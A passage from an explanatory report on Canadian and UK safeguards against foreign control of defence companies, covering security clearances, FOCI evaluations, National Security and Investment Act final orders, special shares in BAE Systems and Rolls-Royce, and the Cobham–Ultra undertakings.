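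The resolution also does not prevent the parent from selling the Halifax company. If the buyer were foreign, the clearance would be reviewed, and if the buyer came from an ineligible country, the company would lose its eligibility and the navy would have to find another sonar supplier. The parent could also close the plant without breaking its promise about the drawings, as long as the company handled the drawings properly.

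Parent exclusion therefore restricts what the owner may see fairly strongly, at least on paper, but barely limits what the owner may decide. It suits cases where the government trusts the owner to run the business but has no reason to show it any secrets. If officials worry that the owner will use its votes against Canada's interests, they need a different safeguard.

### When Canada evaluates foreign control

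Canada examines the owner's wider power through a foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) evaluation. In *Organization screening*, apparently the earlier text, Public Services and Procurement Canada requires one for contracts that involve NATO classified, foreign classified or communications-security (COMSEC) material, which covers the codes and equipment that keep messages unreadable to outsiders. Officials can also require an evaluation in any other case. A company that already has a clearance still needs an evaluation if its new contract requires one.

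The current manual's passage on foreign control omits this list. The 2022 notice to procurement officers sets a different test, requiring an evaluation wherever officials assume that an outside party dominates a Canadian facility enough to gain unauthorised access to "extremely sensitive" information or assets. The two could give different answers for a company with a dominant foreign owner and a contract for purely Canadian secrets, because the old list depends on the material in the contract and the 2022 test depends largely on the owner's power. Such a company would be unwise to assume it is exempt, especially as the current manual still lets officials suspend a clearance if a company refuses to provide ownership information that its contract requires.

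The earlier text also makes each result specific to a contract, because officials assess the risk of the particular goods or services. A company that repairs trucks under a Secret contract might not need an evaluation. If it then bids to build encryption devices, the same foreign owner could learn how Canada protects its messages, so officials need to ask about the owner again. NATO and foreign material raises a further concern because Canada has promised other governments that it will protect their secrets. The result stays valid during the contract unless the degree of potential foreign control changes.

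The old manual shows how extensive the questions can be. A company had to trace its ownership up to the ultimate owner and disclose its foreign directors, contracts, debts and sources of income. It also had to describe any actual or potential foreign control over the election, appointment or tenure of its directors, a power that parent exclusion does not restrict in the Halifax example.

Foreign control doesn't automatically disqualify a company. If the assessment is unfavourable, officials discuss with the company and the customer department whether any measures could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If none can, the program may declare the company ineligible, at its sole discretion. The current manual's passage on foreign control does not list the possible measures. Fasken warned its clients that the assessment and the remedies can vary considerably between contractors, and that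 concerns can arise even when the owner comes from a close ally such as the United States. A company may also change its degree of foreign control unintentionally, for instance when a reorganisation for tax reasons moves decisions to a holding company abroad, so companies have to notify the program in advance.

This discretion lets the government ask more of an owner it distrusts without imposing the same burden on everyone. But an owner that has satisfied officials on one contract can't be sure of satisfying them on the next. The system is also hard to judge from outside, because two companies with similar owners might receive quite different terms, and only the officials would know whether there was a good reason.

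### The Controlled Goods Program

Canada separately controls military equipment through the Controlled Goods Program, which applies even when nothing is classified. According to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Controlled Goods Regulations* (2015), the government created the program in April 2001 to protect items specifically designed or modified for military use, such as tanks, combat aircraft and torpedoes. Public Services and Procurement Canada tells bidders in a standard tender clause that only people and companies that are registered, exempt or excluded may examine, possess or transfer these goods within Canada.

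Under the Controlled Goods Program, an "excluded" person may handle the goods without registering. The word has the opposite meaning in parent exclusion, where an excluded parent company may not see its subsidiary's classified material.

A company that makes tank parts only for export must register even if it never works for the Canadian government. A company that writes a Secret report on naval strategy needs a facility security clearance but may never handle controlled goods. Many defence manufacturers will need both registration and clearance, and one does not replace the other.

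Under the program, a designated official assesses the employees who will have access to the goods. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Guideline for designated officials* requires this official to be an employee who is a citizen or permanent resident, ordinarily lives in Canada, and passes a security assessment. The current contract manual requires the company security officer to be a citizen, so a permanent resident could be the designated official but not the company security officer. The department's *Application for Registration* (2024) also requires a company to name the individuals and businesses that own it and give each one's percentage.

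The program also covers technical information about controlled goods. If a tender contains such information, a bidder must be registered, exempt or excluded before receiving it. This rule is relevant to the British argument over eXception PCB and the technical data that came with its orders for F-35 circuit boards. If the boards counted as specifically designed for a military aircraft, a similar firm in Canada might have had to register and name its Chinese owner before receiving the data, even though it held nothing classified.

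## Attaching conditions to a UK takeover

The British clearance rules leave a foreign parent with most of its power to choose directors and close factories, but ministers can restrict that power when the company is taken over. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, whose main provisions took effect on 4 January 2022, a minister can issue a binding decision, called a final order, that blocks a purchase, reverses it, or approves it with conditions.

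### From notification to final order

The Act applies when a buyer gains control of a company, which can happen in stages as its stake rises above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more. An agreement that lets an investor materially influence the company's policy also counts, whatever the size of its stake. The Act covers assets too, such as the know-how for a vision sensor listed in the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). The buyer doesn't have to be foreign. The UK government's *Acquisition of Amiosec Limited by Pen10 Ltd* (2025) records a final order on a deal between two British companies.

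In the most sensitive sectors, a buyer that will cross one of the percentage thresholds must notify the government and wait for approval. The law firm HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 two and a half years on* counted 17 such sectors, including defence. A purchase made without approval has no legal effect. Notification is voluntary in other sectors and for deals that give the buyer only influence. The government consulted on the system between July and October 2025, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), so the list of sectors may change.

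Cabinet Office officials have 30 working days for a first review, and Dechert reports that most deals clear at this stage. A minister who reasonably suspects that a deal may create a risk to national security can call it in for a full assessment. This takes up to 30 more working days, which the minister can extend by 45, or by longer if the buyer agrees. The minister can freeze the deal in the meantime. Before using the call-in power, the government had to publish a statement of how it expected to use it. Under that statement, officials consider what the target company does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer will gain.

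A minister can also call in a deal that nobody notified, normally within six months of learning about it and within five years of its completion. This power covers some deals made before the Act took effect, such as FTDI Holding's acquisition of 80.2% of a Scottish semiconductor company. On 5 November 2024 the minister ordered FTDI, which ultimately belongs to Chinese state-backed funds, to sell the stake. FTDI challenged the order in the High Court, partly over the time limits for calling in a deal, and lost (*FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor*, 2025). According to the law firm Forsters' *2:nil*, this was the second failed challenge to a final order, and both judgments left the assessment of national security risk to the government. A buyer who thinks a condition is excessive therefore has little hope of persuading a judge to reassess the risk.

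Before making a final order, the minister must find that the deal is more likely than not to create a risk to national security. The minister must also reasonably consider each condition necessary and proportionate for preventing, remedying or mitigating that risk. An order therefore could not require a factory to stay open just to save jobs, but it could do so if the armed forces depended on the factory's output. Dechert describes two orders of this kind, on the technology companies Oxford Ionics and Oxford Nanoscience, which required certain hardware, infrastructure and manufacturing capacity to remain in the UK for government programmes.

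Those orders restrict a commercial decision that a clearance leaves to the owner. They can bind the owner long after the purchase, because a final order lasts until the time it specifies or until a minister revokes it. Such a condition could have helped at the Rugby motor factory if a minister had imposed it when General Electric bought the business. The Act gives ministers no general power to add one later, when an existing owner decides to move production without selling anything.

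### How ministers intervened before 2022

Ministers previously relied on the Enterprise Act 2002, which is mainly a competition law. It let them intervene in a merger on a few public-interest grounds, including national security. The merger usually had to be large enough for a competition review, but the thresholds were lower for some military and advanced technology businesses, and ministers had a special route for certain defence contractors. Buyers did not have to give notice of a merger. A minister with concerns could accept undertakings from the buyer instead of sending the merger for a longer investigation.

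Gardner Aerospace, which already belonged to the Chinese company Shaanxi Ligeance, went through this process in 2018 when it wanted to buy another British parts maker, Northern Aerospace. The minister intervened, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the companies not to take steps that might prejudice the decision. The minister then ended the intervention and returned the case to the CMA through the UK government's *Notice given pursuant to Section 56 of the Enterprise Act 2002*. The deal went ahead without national security conditions.

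The 2021 Act took national security out of the Enterprise Act and gave it a separate procedure with no minimum turnover or market share. Cases that ministers had already opened, including Cobham's purchase of Ultra Electronics, finished under the old law. Under that law, a minister could get binding promises without a full investigation only if the buyer offered acceptable ones. Ministers can now write the conditions themselves and impose them without the buyer's consent, although buyers can make their case before the decision and in practice may still negotiate over the terms.

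### An observer at Gardner Aerospace

Gardner came before ministers again four years later. It was short of money after the pandemic, and Sichuan Development, a state-backed Chinese investor, was to rescue it by exchanging debt for shares, according to Caixin Global's *UK Court Says Ex-Exec Sought to Derail Chinese Rescue of Aerospace Firm* (2026). The investment was in Gardner's parent, Ligeance. Gardner is not purely a defence firm, since it mainly supplies Airbus and makes components for Rolls-Royce engines, but it also makes parts for the A400M military aircraft and is the closest to a defence firm among the cases here.

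The minister allowed the investment on 10 October 2022. The UK government's *Publication of Notice of Final Order* (2022) lists five conditions:

- Gardner must restrict the information it shares with Ligeance and Sichuan Development.
- It must have specified security measures in place.
- Representatives of both owners must leave its board.
- A government observer must join the board.
- The government must receive notice of any transfer of assets from Gardner to the owners.

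This is much stricter than the clearance requirement that half the board be British, because the parent loses all its board representatives and a government official can hear the remaining directors' discussions.

The observer can't vote, however, so if the directors decide to sell machinery to the owners, the observer can warn officials but can't stop the sale. The published condition requires only notice of such a transfer. The observer's value depends on whether officials have other powers and enough time to use them. A good observer might also change how the directors behave, because the directors would know that the government will hear about a proposal before they act on it.

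It is unclear how much this observer can learn, because the UK government did not say which papers the observer receives, whether the observer can attend board committees, or whether the directors may meet without the observer. It also did not say who chooses the directors who replace the owners' representatives. If Ligeance still chooses them, it could appoint people who do not formally represent it but expect it to reward them. The full order may deal with this.

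The UK government varied the order on 13 March 2024, keeping all five conditions and clarifying some of the security requirements (*Acquisition of Ligeance Aerospace Technology Co. Ltd*, 2024). Officials were evidently still managing the case 17 months after approving it, which is an advantage of an order over simply allowing or blocking a deal.

Waiting for approval can harm a company that needs cash. Caixin Global reports that a former Gardner executive secretly lobbied against the rescue and misled NatWest, a lender to the company, by saying that regulatory uncertainty limited Ligeance's ability to provide funds. The dispute cost more than £12 million. The executive's conduct caused the trouble, but the unfinished national security review made his claim more plausible.

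### Vetted directors and reserved decisions at Agile Analog

The government can also control a board by deciding who may sit on it. On 26 June 2025 the minister allowed Delin Ventures to increase its stake in Agile Analog to 75% or more. The UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025) describes Agile Analog as a supplier to the microelectronics industry; it is not a defence firm. The order requires "certain members" of its board to hold UK national security vetting clearance, and regulates the board's composition and decisions about that composition. Agile Analog must also notify the government before it transfers assets or intellectual property to Delin.

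Vetting lets officials reject someone they consider untrustworthy before that person learns anything sensitive, but it does not make the person independent of the owner. The rules on board composition may require independent directors, but the UK government did not publish those rules, how many directors need vetting, or why it was worried about Delin. *Delin's control of UK's Agile cleared with security conditions* (Menon, 2025) reported that Delin's founder, Igor Linshits, was a developer of the Russian internet company mail.ru and of property in Moscow. That may explain the concern, but the government has not confirmed it.

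The order's terms on decision-making could include reserved decisions, which the company may take only with the consent of the government or of particular directors. For example, the order could require a cleared director's agreement before the board hires a foreign contractor or licenses a design. The notice doesn't list any reserved decisions at Agile Analog, so the case shows only that ministers regulate decisions through the board. Dechert gives clearer examples from other orders, which require companies to get government approval before they appoint an operator or sell, lease or license part of a facility. The government can therefore block an owner's plan even if every director supports it.

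A later notice, the UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025), changed a deadline for meeting "certain criteria" in the order from 17 December 2025. It didn't identify the criteria or explain the change. The parties may have needed longer to find and vet directors, or the delay may have been unrelated to the board.

### Security committees at telecoms companies

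A committee can control sensitive work without changing how the board runs the rest of the business. Emirates Telecommunications, a United Arab Emirates company, held almost 15% of the British telecoms company Vodafone and was to put a director on its board, according to Morningstar's *UK strikes Vodafone deal after UAE stake national security fears*. The stake was well below the lowest percentage threshold, but the minister could still act because the companies' agreement would let Emirates Telecommunications materially influence Vodafone's policy.

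The order of 24 January 2024 required Vodafone to set up a national security committee to oversee sensitive work affecting UK national security. *The rights and interests conferred to Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC* (UK government, 2024) lists concerns including Vodafone's contribution to cyber security and its services to government departments, some of which support national security. Vodafone is not a defence firm, but a defence contractor could have the same problem, in which a small part of the company does sensitive work and the foreign investor mainly wants a return from the rest.

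Vodafone must also meet requirements on the composition of its board and the membership and functions of its committees. The government withheld these terms, as the law firm Paul Hastings' *Minority stakes beware of UK national security risks* pointed out. The terms matter because a committee of independent, security-cleared directors that can overrule management would be a strong safeguard, whereas one that investors' nominees could join and that could only advise the main board would be weak.

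The government required the same kind of committee when Vodafone merged its British business with Three, a mobile network owned by the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison. The order is dated 9 May 2024 (UK government, *Merger between Hutchison 3G UK Holdings Limited and Vodafone Limited*, 2024). The committee must include a technical group to monitor a specified list of cyber, physical and personnel security topics, according to Alliance News' *UK government approves Vodafone Three merger with conditions*. The technical group is a sensible addition, since a director can't easily judge whether an engineer's remote access to a network is safe. The order on Ultra PMES, a defence business formerly part of Ultra Electronics, required a security sub-committee.

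### Advance notice at Harbour Energy

The order on Harbour Energy, which is an oil and gas producer and not a defence firm, restricts the board much less. On 30 July 2024 the minister allowed the German chemicals company BASF to acquire 46.5% of Harbour. The concern was about another party to the deal, LetterOne, an investment group with Russian founders. According to the UK government's *Acquisition of 46.5% of Harbour Energy plc by BASF Handels- und Exportgesellschaft* (2024), Russia or affiliated entities might interrupt gas supplies to British customers.

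Harbour must warn the minister before LetterOne appoints a director or makes a share conversion that would give it 10% or more of the ordinary shares. The warning gives the minister time to consider using further powers under the Act, but the order doesn't forbid either step. Unusually, the published notice states the triggers in full, so outsiders can see how little the condition requires. Such a light condition seems reasonable for a danger that might never arise, because the government avoids imposing a permanent structure on Harbour. But it works only if Harbour gives the warning and officials respond quickly.

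The other notices are harder to assess because the law requires the government to publish the fact that it has made a final order, but not the order's full terms. The government doesn't have to publish anything about a deal before then. It is easy to justify keeping a list of vulnerable equipment secret, but harder to justify withholding whether a committee can overrule the board, since any foreign owner subject to the order already knows. The secrecy also means that future buyers can't learn from earlier cases what they will have to accept.

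### Special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce

All of these conditions depend on a transaction. The government's special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, each with a face value of £1, give it rights whether or not anyone is buying either company. The shares date from the privatisations of the 1980s, when the state sold the companies but wanted to keep them under British control.

BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out four rules that the company can't change without the government's consent:

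- No foreign person, or group of foreign persons acting together, may have a voting interest above 15%.
- A majority of the directors must be British.
- Any chief executive or executive chair must be British.
- If the company has a non-executive chair and a non-executive deputy chair, one of them must be British.

Directors enforce the ownership limit through the share register. They must refuse to register a transfer that would take a foreign holder above 15%, and they require a declaration stating whether a new holder is foreign. The government can attend shareholders' meetings and speak on business affecting its share, but it has no vote. BAE Systems' *Board governance* page dates the current articles of association, the company's internal rulebook, to 7 May 2025.

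The 15% limit applies to each foreign investor or coordinated group, so foreign investors can own much more in total. Of two American investment managers, Capital Group told BAE Systems in January 2026 that its interest was 11.04%, and BlackRock had reported 9.9%. Their combined interest exceeds 15%, which is allowed as long as they don't act together. The rule is meant to stop any one foreign owner from taking control, and it leaves the company free to raise money abroad.

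Rolls-Royce has a similar 15% limit on individual foreign holdings. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the company needs the government's consent to dispose of all or a material part of its nuclear propulsion business, which makes reactors for the Royal Navy's submarines, or of the group's assets as a whole. It also needs consent to change its rules on directors' nationality, which the report doesn't set out.

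The veto's reach depends on the definition of "material". The current articles date from 23 May 2024, but an earlier version, Rolls-Royce (2022), defined it as at least 25% of the relevant net assets or average profits, with the sale price as an alternative measure. Selling a fifth of the nuclear business by each of these measures would not have needed consent, unless connected sales took the total to 25%. The 2022 articles also exempted transfers within the group, so Rolls-Royce could have moved nuclear assets to a foreign subsidiary without triggering this veto, although export controls and its defence contracts would still have applied.

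The Ministry of Defence adds protection through its contracts with BAE Systems for the Dreadnought and Astute submarines. If the ministry considers a change of control contrary to national security, the change may not proceed until both sides agree on what to do. If it proceeds anyway, the ministry can end the contracts immediately. Doing so would harm the new owner, but it might harm the navy more, because no other British yard could quickly finish a nuclear submarine.

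### Why a special share suits a company that is still British

The main rights in these shares prevent foreign control from arising but would do little to manage it once it exists. A 15% limit is useless in a subsidiary that an American group already wholly owns, unless the government forces the group to sell. A special share in this form also doesn't restrict which documents an owner may read, put an official in the boardroom or create a committee for classified work. BAE Systems doesn't need these protections against a foreign parent because the limit prevents it from having one.

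BAE Systems is itself a foreign owner in the United States, where it runs its subsidiary under a special security agreement, renewed from 5 January 2023. American officials allow the British company to own the business but control how it uses its power as owner. In Britain, by contrast, the government uses the special share to prevent the parent company from coming under foreign control.

The distinction isn't absolute, because the Rolls-Royce veto over disposals would still be useful if the company somehow became foreign-owned. A government could also demand a special share in a foreign-owned subsidiary, with vetoes over closing a plant or moving designs abroad. These would work much like the reserved decisions in a final order. But the existing special shares contain few vetoes that would restrain a foreign parent in everyday business.

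Special shares once faced a serious objection under European law. The British government held one in BAA, which owned Heathrow and other airports. BAA's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the voting shares and required the government's consent before the company gave up control of certain airports. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (13 May 2003), the European Court of Justice held that these rules breached the free movement of capital. Britain had argued that they treated British and foreign investors alike and belonged to ordinary company law. The court replied that the rules could still deter investors from other member states, and that the state had used its public authority to create them.

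The judgment did not strike down the shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. European treaties allow exceptions for public security and arms production, which a government can invoke more convincingly for a submarine builder than for an airport company. Without those exceptions, the limits at the two defence companies would have been even harder to defend than BAA's, because they apply only to foreigners. The free movement rule no longer binds Britain, which has left the European Union, but it remains relevant to member states that want to copy the British shares, especially outside defence.

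### Which condition would stop a factory from moving

Suppose a foreign group buys a British maker of submarine valves and two years later wants to move production abroad. If the only condition is a government observer, officials hear about the plan early, but the board can still approve it. If the only condition is that some directors need vetting, officials have checked that those directors can keep secrets, but they may all vote for the move because it saves money.

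A national security committee might stop the company from sending classified drawings to the new factory, but it probably couldn't stop the move itself if its remit were limited to information security. A special share like the one in BAE Systems would have prevented the group from buying the company, but if the government had waived its ownership limit, the remaining rules on British directors would not stop the move. The Rolls-Royce version would help only if the move involved a large enough disposal outside the company's own group.

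To keep a factory in Britain, the government would need a condition that names it and either requires production to stay or requires the owner to get government consent before moving or closing it. This is the most direct way to restrict an owner's decisions, but officials have to foresee the problem when they write the order. They can't list everything an owner might do in the next 20 years, so it makes sense to combine a few named vetoes with an observer or a committee that can alert them to anything else. The published conditions for Gardner include an observer and restrictions on information, but no veto over closing a plant.

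## A worked case: the sale and resale of Ultra Electronics

Cobham, owned by the American private equity firm Advent International, bought the British defence company Ultra Electronics in 2022. Ministers published nearly all the promises they accepted from the buyer, far more than they reveal about a final order. Within three years they had approved the sale of two parts of Ultra to other groups, so the case also shows what happens to such promises when an owner sells.

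### Advent's purchase of Cobham

Advent announced its bid for Cobham in July 2019, and ministers intervened under the Enterprise Act 2002 that September. They then consulted the public on the undertakings Advent had offered. Of the 27 responses, 12 opposed the undertakings and five supported them, according to the UK government's *Anticipated acquisition of Cobham plc by AI Convoy Bidco Ltd*. (Advent's funds owned AI Convoy, which had nothing to do with artificial intelligence.) The business secretary accepted the undertakings on 20 December without changing their substance, and Advent took over Cobham in January 2020.

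AI Convoy and Cobham's *Enterprise Act 2002 Undertakings* mostly repeated and extended the ordinary clearance rules. They required half-British boards and a British chairman for Cobham. Advent could not move the defence work abroad without written approval, or withdraw a service within five years if the government still wanted it. If Advent decided to sell a defence business, it had to tell officials within five business days and name the potential buyer before giving it access to the books. The undertakings did not provide for a government director or give officials the power to make Advent sell.

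The undertakings also stopped applying to any business that Advent sold, and the buyer did not have to take them on. Advent sold several Cobham businesses and was criticised for it, the defence publisher Janes reported. Private equity firms normally make their money by selling companies, so the sales don't suggest that Advent broke a promise. But with each sale, the government had to decide again what protection it needed, and until 2022 it had to do so under the Enterprise Act.

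Advent made its economic promises separately, to the Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for listed companies. These included keeping the headquarters of named parts of the group in the UK, according to the UK government's *Proposed acquisition of Cobham plc by AI Convoy Bidco Limited*.

### The bid for Ultra

On 16 August 2021, Cobham and Ultra announced that Cobham had agreed to buy Ultra for £2.6 billion. Ultra makes submarine-hunting equipment and control systems for the Trident submarines that carry Britain's nuclear weapons, according to Alliance News' *UK government set to green light Ultra Electronics takeover*. The companies expected ministers to object, and in the bid announcement they agreed to offer the government legally binding commitments.

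Kwasi Kwarteng, then the business secretary, intervened two days later on grounds of national security. He also stopped Ultra from telling Cobham about its work for the government, as he told the chair of a parliamentary committee in *Proposed takeover of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc by Cobham Ultra Acquisitions Limited* (Kwarteng, 2021). The order, *The Public Interest Merger Reference* (UK government, 2021), even covered parts that Ultra sold to other companies for use in government equipment. Every ten working days a senior person at Ultra had to certify that the company was complying. Buyers usually want to inspect a company's contracts before completing a purchase, so without the order Cobham could have learned about Ultra's government work and kept that knowledge even if ministers then blocked the deal.

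The Competition and Markets Authority reported on the deal in January 2022, and ministers published draft undertakings on 23 June. The UK government's *Anticipated acquisition of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc by Cobham Ultra Acquisitions Limited* (2022) identified three risks. Under Cobham, critical services might stop, get worse or move abroad; supplies might become less secure; and unauthorised people might see classified material or learn about unique technology. The first two risks come from an owner's power to make decisions, so secrecy rules alone would not have been enough.

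Only two respondents replied to the consultation, which closed on 3 July. The UK government's decision notice, *Anticipated acquisition of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc by Cobham Ultra Acquisitions Limited*, gives the closing date as 10 July, which is four days after the decision. Ministers made two small changes to the draft. The draft had required all staff on sensitive work to hold Developed Vetting, a particularly thorough clearance. Some of Ultra's staff held only the lower Security Check, so the accepted version lets government departments set the clearance level. The other change gave the companies three extra months to find any sensitive contracts they had overlooked, as the draft already did for sensitive assets.

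Kwarteng accepted the undertakings on 6 July 2022, and a court approved the takeover on 28 July, as Ultra Electronics' *Court sanction of scheme of arrangement* (2022) records.

### Two separate companies for the sensitive work

As the main safeguard, Cobham and Ultra's *Enterprise Act 2002 Undertakings* required Ultra to move its sensitive contracts, and everything it needed to carry them out, into one or more wholly owned UK companies within three months of the takeover. The undertakings call each of these companies a SecureCo, and the UK government's *Update on the proposed acquisition of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc by Cobham* (2022) put the number at two. A classified appendix lists the contracts, but the published text names some of the sites involved: a naval site at Rugeley in Staffordshire, and cyber sites at Greenford, Gloucester and Farnborough.

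Cobham keeps its shares in the SecureCos and so receives their profits. It can also take back part of an asset that a SecureCo shares with the rest of Ultra, provided the SecureCo's board reasonably believes that this will not harm any sensitive contract.

The owner gives up much more control over the board than it would under the half-British rule for clearances. Every director of a SecureCo must be a British citizen living in the UK. The chair and a majority of the board must also be independent, meaning they have never had a commercial relationship with Advent or Cobham. These independent directors must have been British from birth, have no second nationality and hold Developed Vetting. Cobham appoints a minority of the directors and can replace them at any time.

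This prevents an owner from filling the board with its own British executives, which the clearance policy alone would allow. But the clauses don't specify who chooses the independent directors, though the SecureCo's articles of association may. If Cobham chooses them, they may hope that it will reappoint them.

A security sub-committee of independent directors oversees the protection of secrets, and its members must promise in writing not to tell Cobham's directors about sensitive discussions. Ultra's UK companies also need written approval before passing government secrets to anyone outside their group, including Advent.

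The articles give the government another form of control. They contain "strategic objectives" for each SecureCo, which the government drafted. British directors must follow their company's constitution, so these objectives give them some legal ground for protecting a defence capability even when that reduces profits. If Cobham wants to change the objectives or the rules on the board, the departments decide, and it needs their written approval. It remains free to change the rest. (The government's press release gave this power of approval to the director it appoints. The clause gives it to the departments, which is safer, because a director also owes duties to the company.)

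### Selling the business, moving it or bringing it under American rules

Cobham may sell a SecureCo, but it has to notify the departments first. It must give notice within five working days of deciding to start a sale, deciding to share detailed information with a possible buyer, or receiving an offer that it means to pursue. It must also name the potential buyer at least ten business days before the buyer starts a detailed inspection. The clause gives officials no veto, so they have to use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to stop the sale or attach conditions. Otherwise, Cobham can choose the buyer and keep the proceeds.

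Cobham and Ultra need written approval from the relevant departments for any reorganisation that would move listed defence work abroad. Ultra must also keep providing each listed service for as long as it is in use, if the government still wants it and negotiates reasonably. Advent's 2019 promise not to withdraw Cobham's services covered only five years.

An exception weakens some of these duties. Where Cobham and Ultra promise to "procure" something, they don't have to take steps that would materially harm their own interests or cost a disproportionate amount. The exception covers, for example, the duty to keep enough capability to fulfil the defence contracts, but apparently not the ban on moving work abroad, which doesn't use the word "procure".

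Another clause limits exposure to American export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) can apply to a British product if it contains American defence parts or technical data, and the manufacturer then needs the US government's permission to export it. An American owner could easily bring a product under ITAR by having its engineers share designs. Cobham and the SecureCos therefore need written approval before they directly do anything likely to bring a sensitive capability under ITAR, and they must give the staff concerned a plan for keeping such capabilities outside it. They can still use American technology elsewhere in the business.

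If the United States changes its rules so that they cover the product anyway, Cobham has not broken its promise, but it must notify the departments and agree a response with them. This exception is sensible, since a company that controls which parts it uses still cannot control American law.

### The government's director

A government department appoints one director to each SecureCo's board and can replace that person at any time. This director votes, unlike the observer at Gardner, and can veto certain decisions.

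Suppose a SecureCo has seven directors with one vote each: four independent directors, two from Cobham and one from the government. The board wants to close a laboratory, which would seriously damage the company's ability to carry out a sensitive contract. The closure needs approval from more than half of the five directors Cobham didn't appoint, including the government's director. If the government's director votes against it, the laboratory stays open even if the other six vote to close it.

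The same rule covers changes to security plans, budgets and staffing, and anything else that could reasonably be expected to harm the sensitive contracts, national security or the strategic objectives. On other business, the board can outvote the director, for example by choosing an ordinary supplier six votes to one. The director must still tell the departments within two business days about anything connected to the sensitive work that might concern national security.

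The other directors might argue that a decision is too minor to need the government's consent, and the clause doesn't name anyone to settle the disagreement. If they went ahead and were wrong, they would have broken the undertakings, and a material breach allows the government to force a sale. The threat of a forced sale probably protects the director's position better than the clause's wording does.

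A veto is less useful when the problem is neglect. The director can stop the board from cutting a budget, but cannot make Cobham pay for a new laboratory.

The director may give the government any board papers about the sensitive work, despite the usual duty to keep a company's business confidential. But officials who negotiate contracts with the SecureCo may not see these papers unless one of Cobham's directors agrees. Without this restriction, the ministry could learn the company's costs before bargaining over the price, and the other directors would have good reason to withhold information from the government's director.

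The director's main duty is to the SecureCo, and it overrides any conflicting duty to the department, except on confidentiality. The director therefore could not properly veto a price increase just because the ministry wanted to save money. When there is a conflict of interest, a majority of the independent directors can suspend the director's access to information on the matter or have the director leave the discussion. The clause doesn't lift the veto in these cases, so on a literal reading the board may still need the consent of a director it has excluded from the discussion.

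The board can dismiss the director for gross misconduct, serious breaches of contract, dishonesty or bringing the company into disrepute, but the department then appoints a successor. If the board merely finds the director difficult, it can ask for a replacement, and the department must consider the request fairly.

The government's director also seems to have no seat on the security sub-committee, because only independent directors may join it, and Cobham and Ultra count the government's director as independent only for votes on the reserved decisions. The departments may not mind, since every member of the sub-committee has Developed Vetting and no earlier tie to the owner, but without its director there, the government could miss the discussions it most wants to hear.

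### Taking the work away from the owner

The government's strongest power is a set of step-in rights, which let it take over the use or ownership of the sensitive work. A department that relies on the SecureCo can use them in three situations:

- A sensitive contract expires, or ends because the company failed to perform it.
- Someone commits a material breach of the rules on SecureCos.
- The department reasonably considers that Advent's or Cobham's continued control is likely to cause material harm to national security.

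In the third case the department must give its reasons in writing, as far as the law allows, but it doesn't have to prove that the owner did anything wrong. It doesn't have to prove wrongdoing in the first case either, since a contract expiring on its normal date appears to be enough.

The department can then demand access to the SecureCo's equipment, staff and intellectual property, including source code and trade secrets. It can require Cobham to sell the SecureCo, or just its sensitive assets, to an independent buyer or to anyone the department names, including the government itself. It can also require Cobham or the SecureCo to pay for training the people who take over. The training matters because a drawing may be of little use without engineers who know how to make the part.

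Cobham keeps the right to a fair market price. The two sides must act reasonably in agreeing on the price, but the clause doesn't provide for a valuer to set it if they can't agree, so a sale could take months. The department could use the SecureCo's assets in the meantime, which makes the delay less dangerous.

The UK government compared these step-in rights to a special share. The special share in BAE Systems keeps a foreign owner out. Step-in rights suit Ultra better because they allow a foreign owner but give the government a way to remove it later. They cover only the SecureCos, so the government could not use them to take over the rest of Ultra.

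### The economic promises

Ministers agreed a second set of promises about jobs and investment, which Cobham's *Deed of Covenant and Undertaking* (2022) kept separate from the national security terms. Cobham promised to keep Ultra's headquarters in the UK. Within three years it would raise spending on engineering research by at least 20%, using its own money, and employ 15% more research engineers and 10% more manufacturing staff. It would also double the number of apprentices and set up a scholarship fund of up to £5 million.

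The business secretary can ask a court to enforce the deed, but breaking it does not trigger the step-in rights. The deed also has generous exceptions. If Cobham makes people redundant in good faith to keep the business competitive, the deed counts them as still employed. Cobham could therefore cut jobs without breaking its promise on staff numbers, though it must give the minister 50 days' notice. If something seriously damages Ultra's business as a whole, Cobham no longer has to keep any of the economic promises. The navy could not rely on these commitments to keep a production line open, though they may have helped ministers defend the takeover in public.

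### Selling Ultra Nuclear and Ultra PMES

The national security undertakings on each business end when Advent sells it. But in 2022 ministers partly closed the gap they had left at Cobham by requiring Advent, if a department asks, to make the sale conditional on the buyer accepting equivalent undertakings. The protection therefore continues only if a department asks for it or ministers impose new conditions under the 2021 Act.

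Ministers imposed one condition on the sale of Ultra Nuclear to a British subsidiary of Curtiss-Wright, an American engineering group. The UK government's *Acquisition of a 100% shareholding in Ultra Nuclear Limited (UK) by Curtiss-Wright*, dated 11 December 2024, requires the companies to keep a facility in the UK that can continue to supply Ultra Nuclear's products and services for British defence programmes. The owner can choose the directors, change the managers and move other work abroad, subject to any clearance or contract that applies.

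The second sale led to much stricter terms. In July 2024 ESCO Technologies, an American company, announced that it would buy a naval business from Ultra Maritime. The business supplies power systems and equipment that manages the magnetic signatures of ships and submarines, which can reveal their position. It has 410 employees and, according to DLA Piper's *UK Chancellor permits acquisition of sole source defence supplier subject to conditions* (2025), is a sole-source supplier to the British and American naval markets. The terms were probably stricter because the Royal Navy could not easily have found another supplier.

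The British part of the business was Ultra PMES. The UK government's *Acquisition of Ultra PMES Limited by ESCO Maritime Solutions Limited* (2025) sets out the conditions of the order, dated 28 February 2025. ESCO's British subsidiary must do the work for UK defence contracts itself, in the UK. It must have a government-appointed director, security clearances for board members, a chief security officer and a security sub-committee for national security matters. It must also follow a government-approved plan on ITAR. In circumstances the notice doesn't describe, the minister can require the companies to sell all the capabilities that support British defence programmes.

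The table compares the published terms.

| Protection | SecureCos, 2022 | Ultra Nuclear, 2024 | Ultra PMES, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
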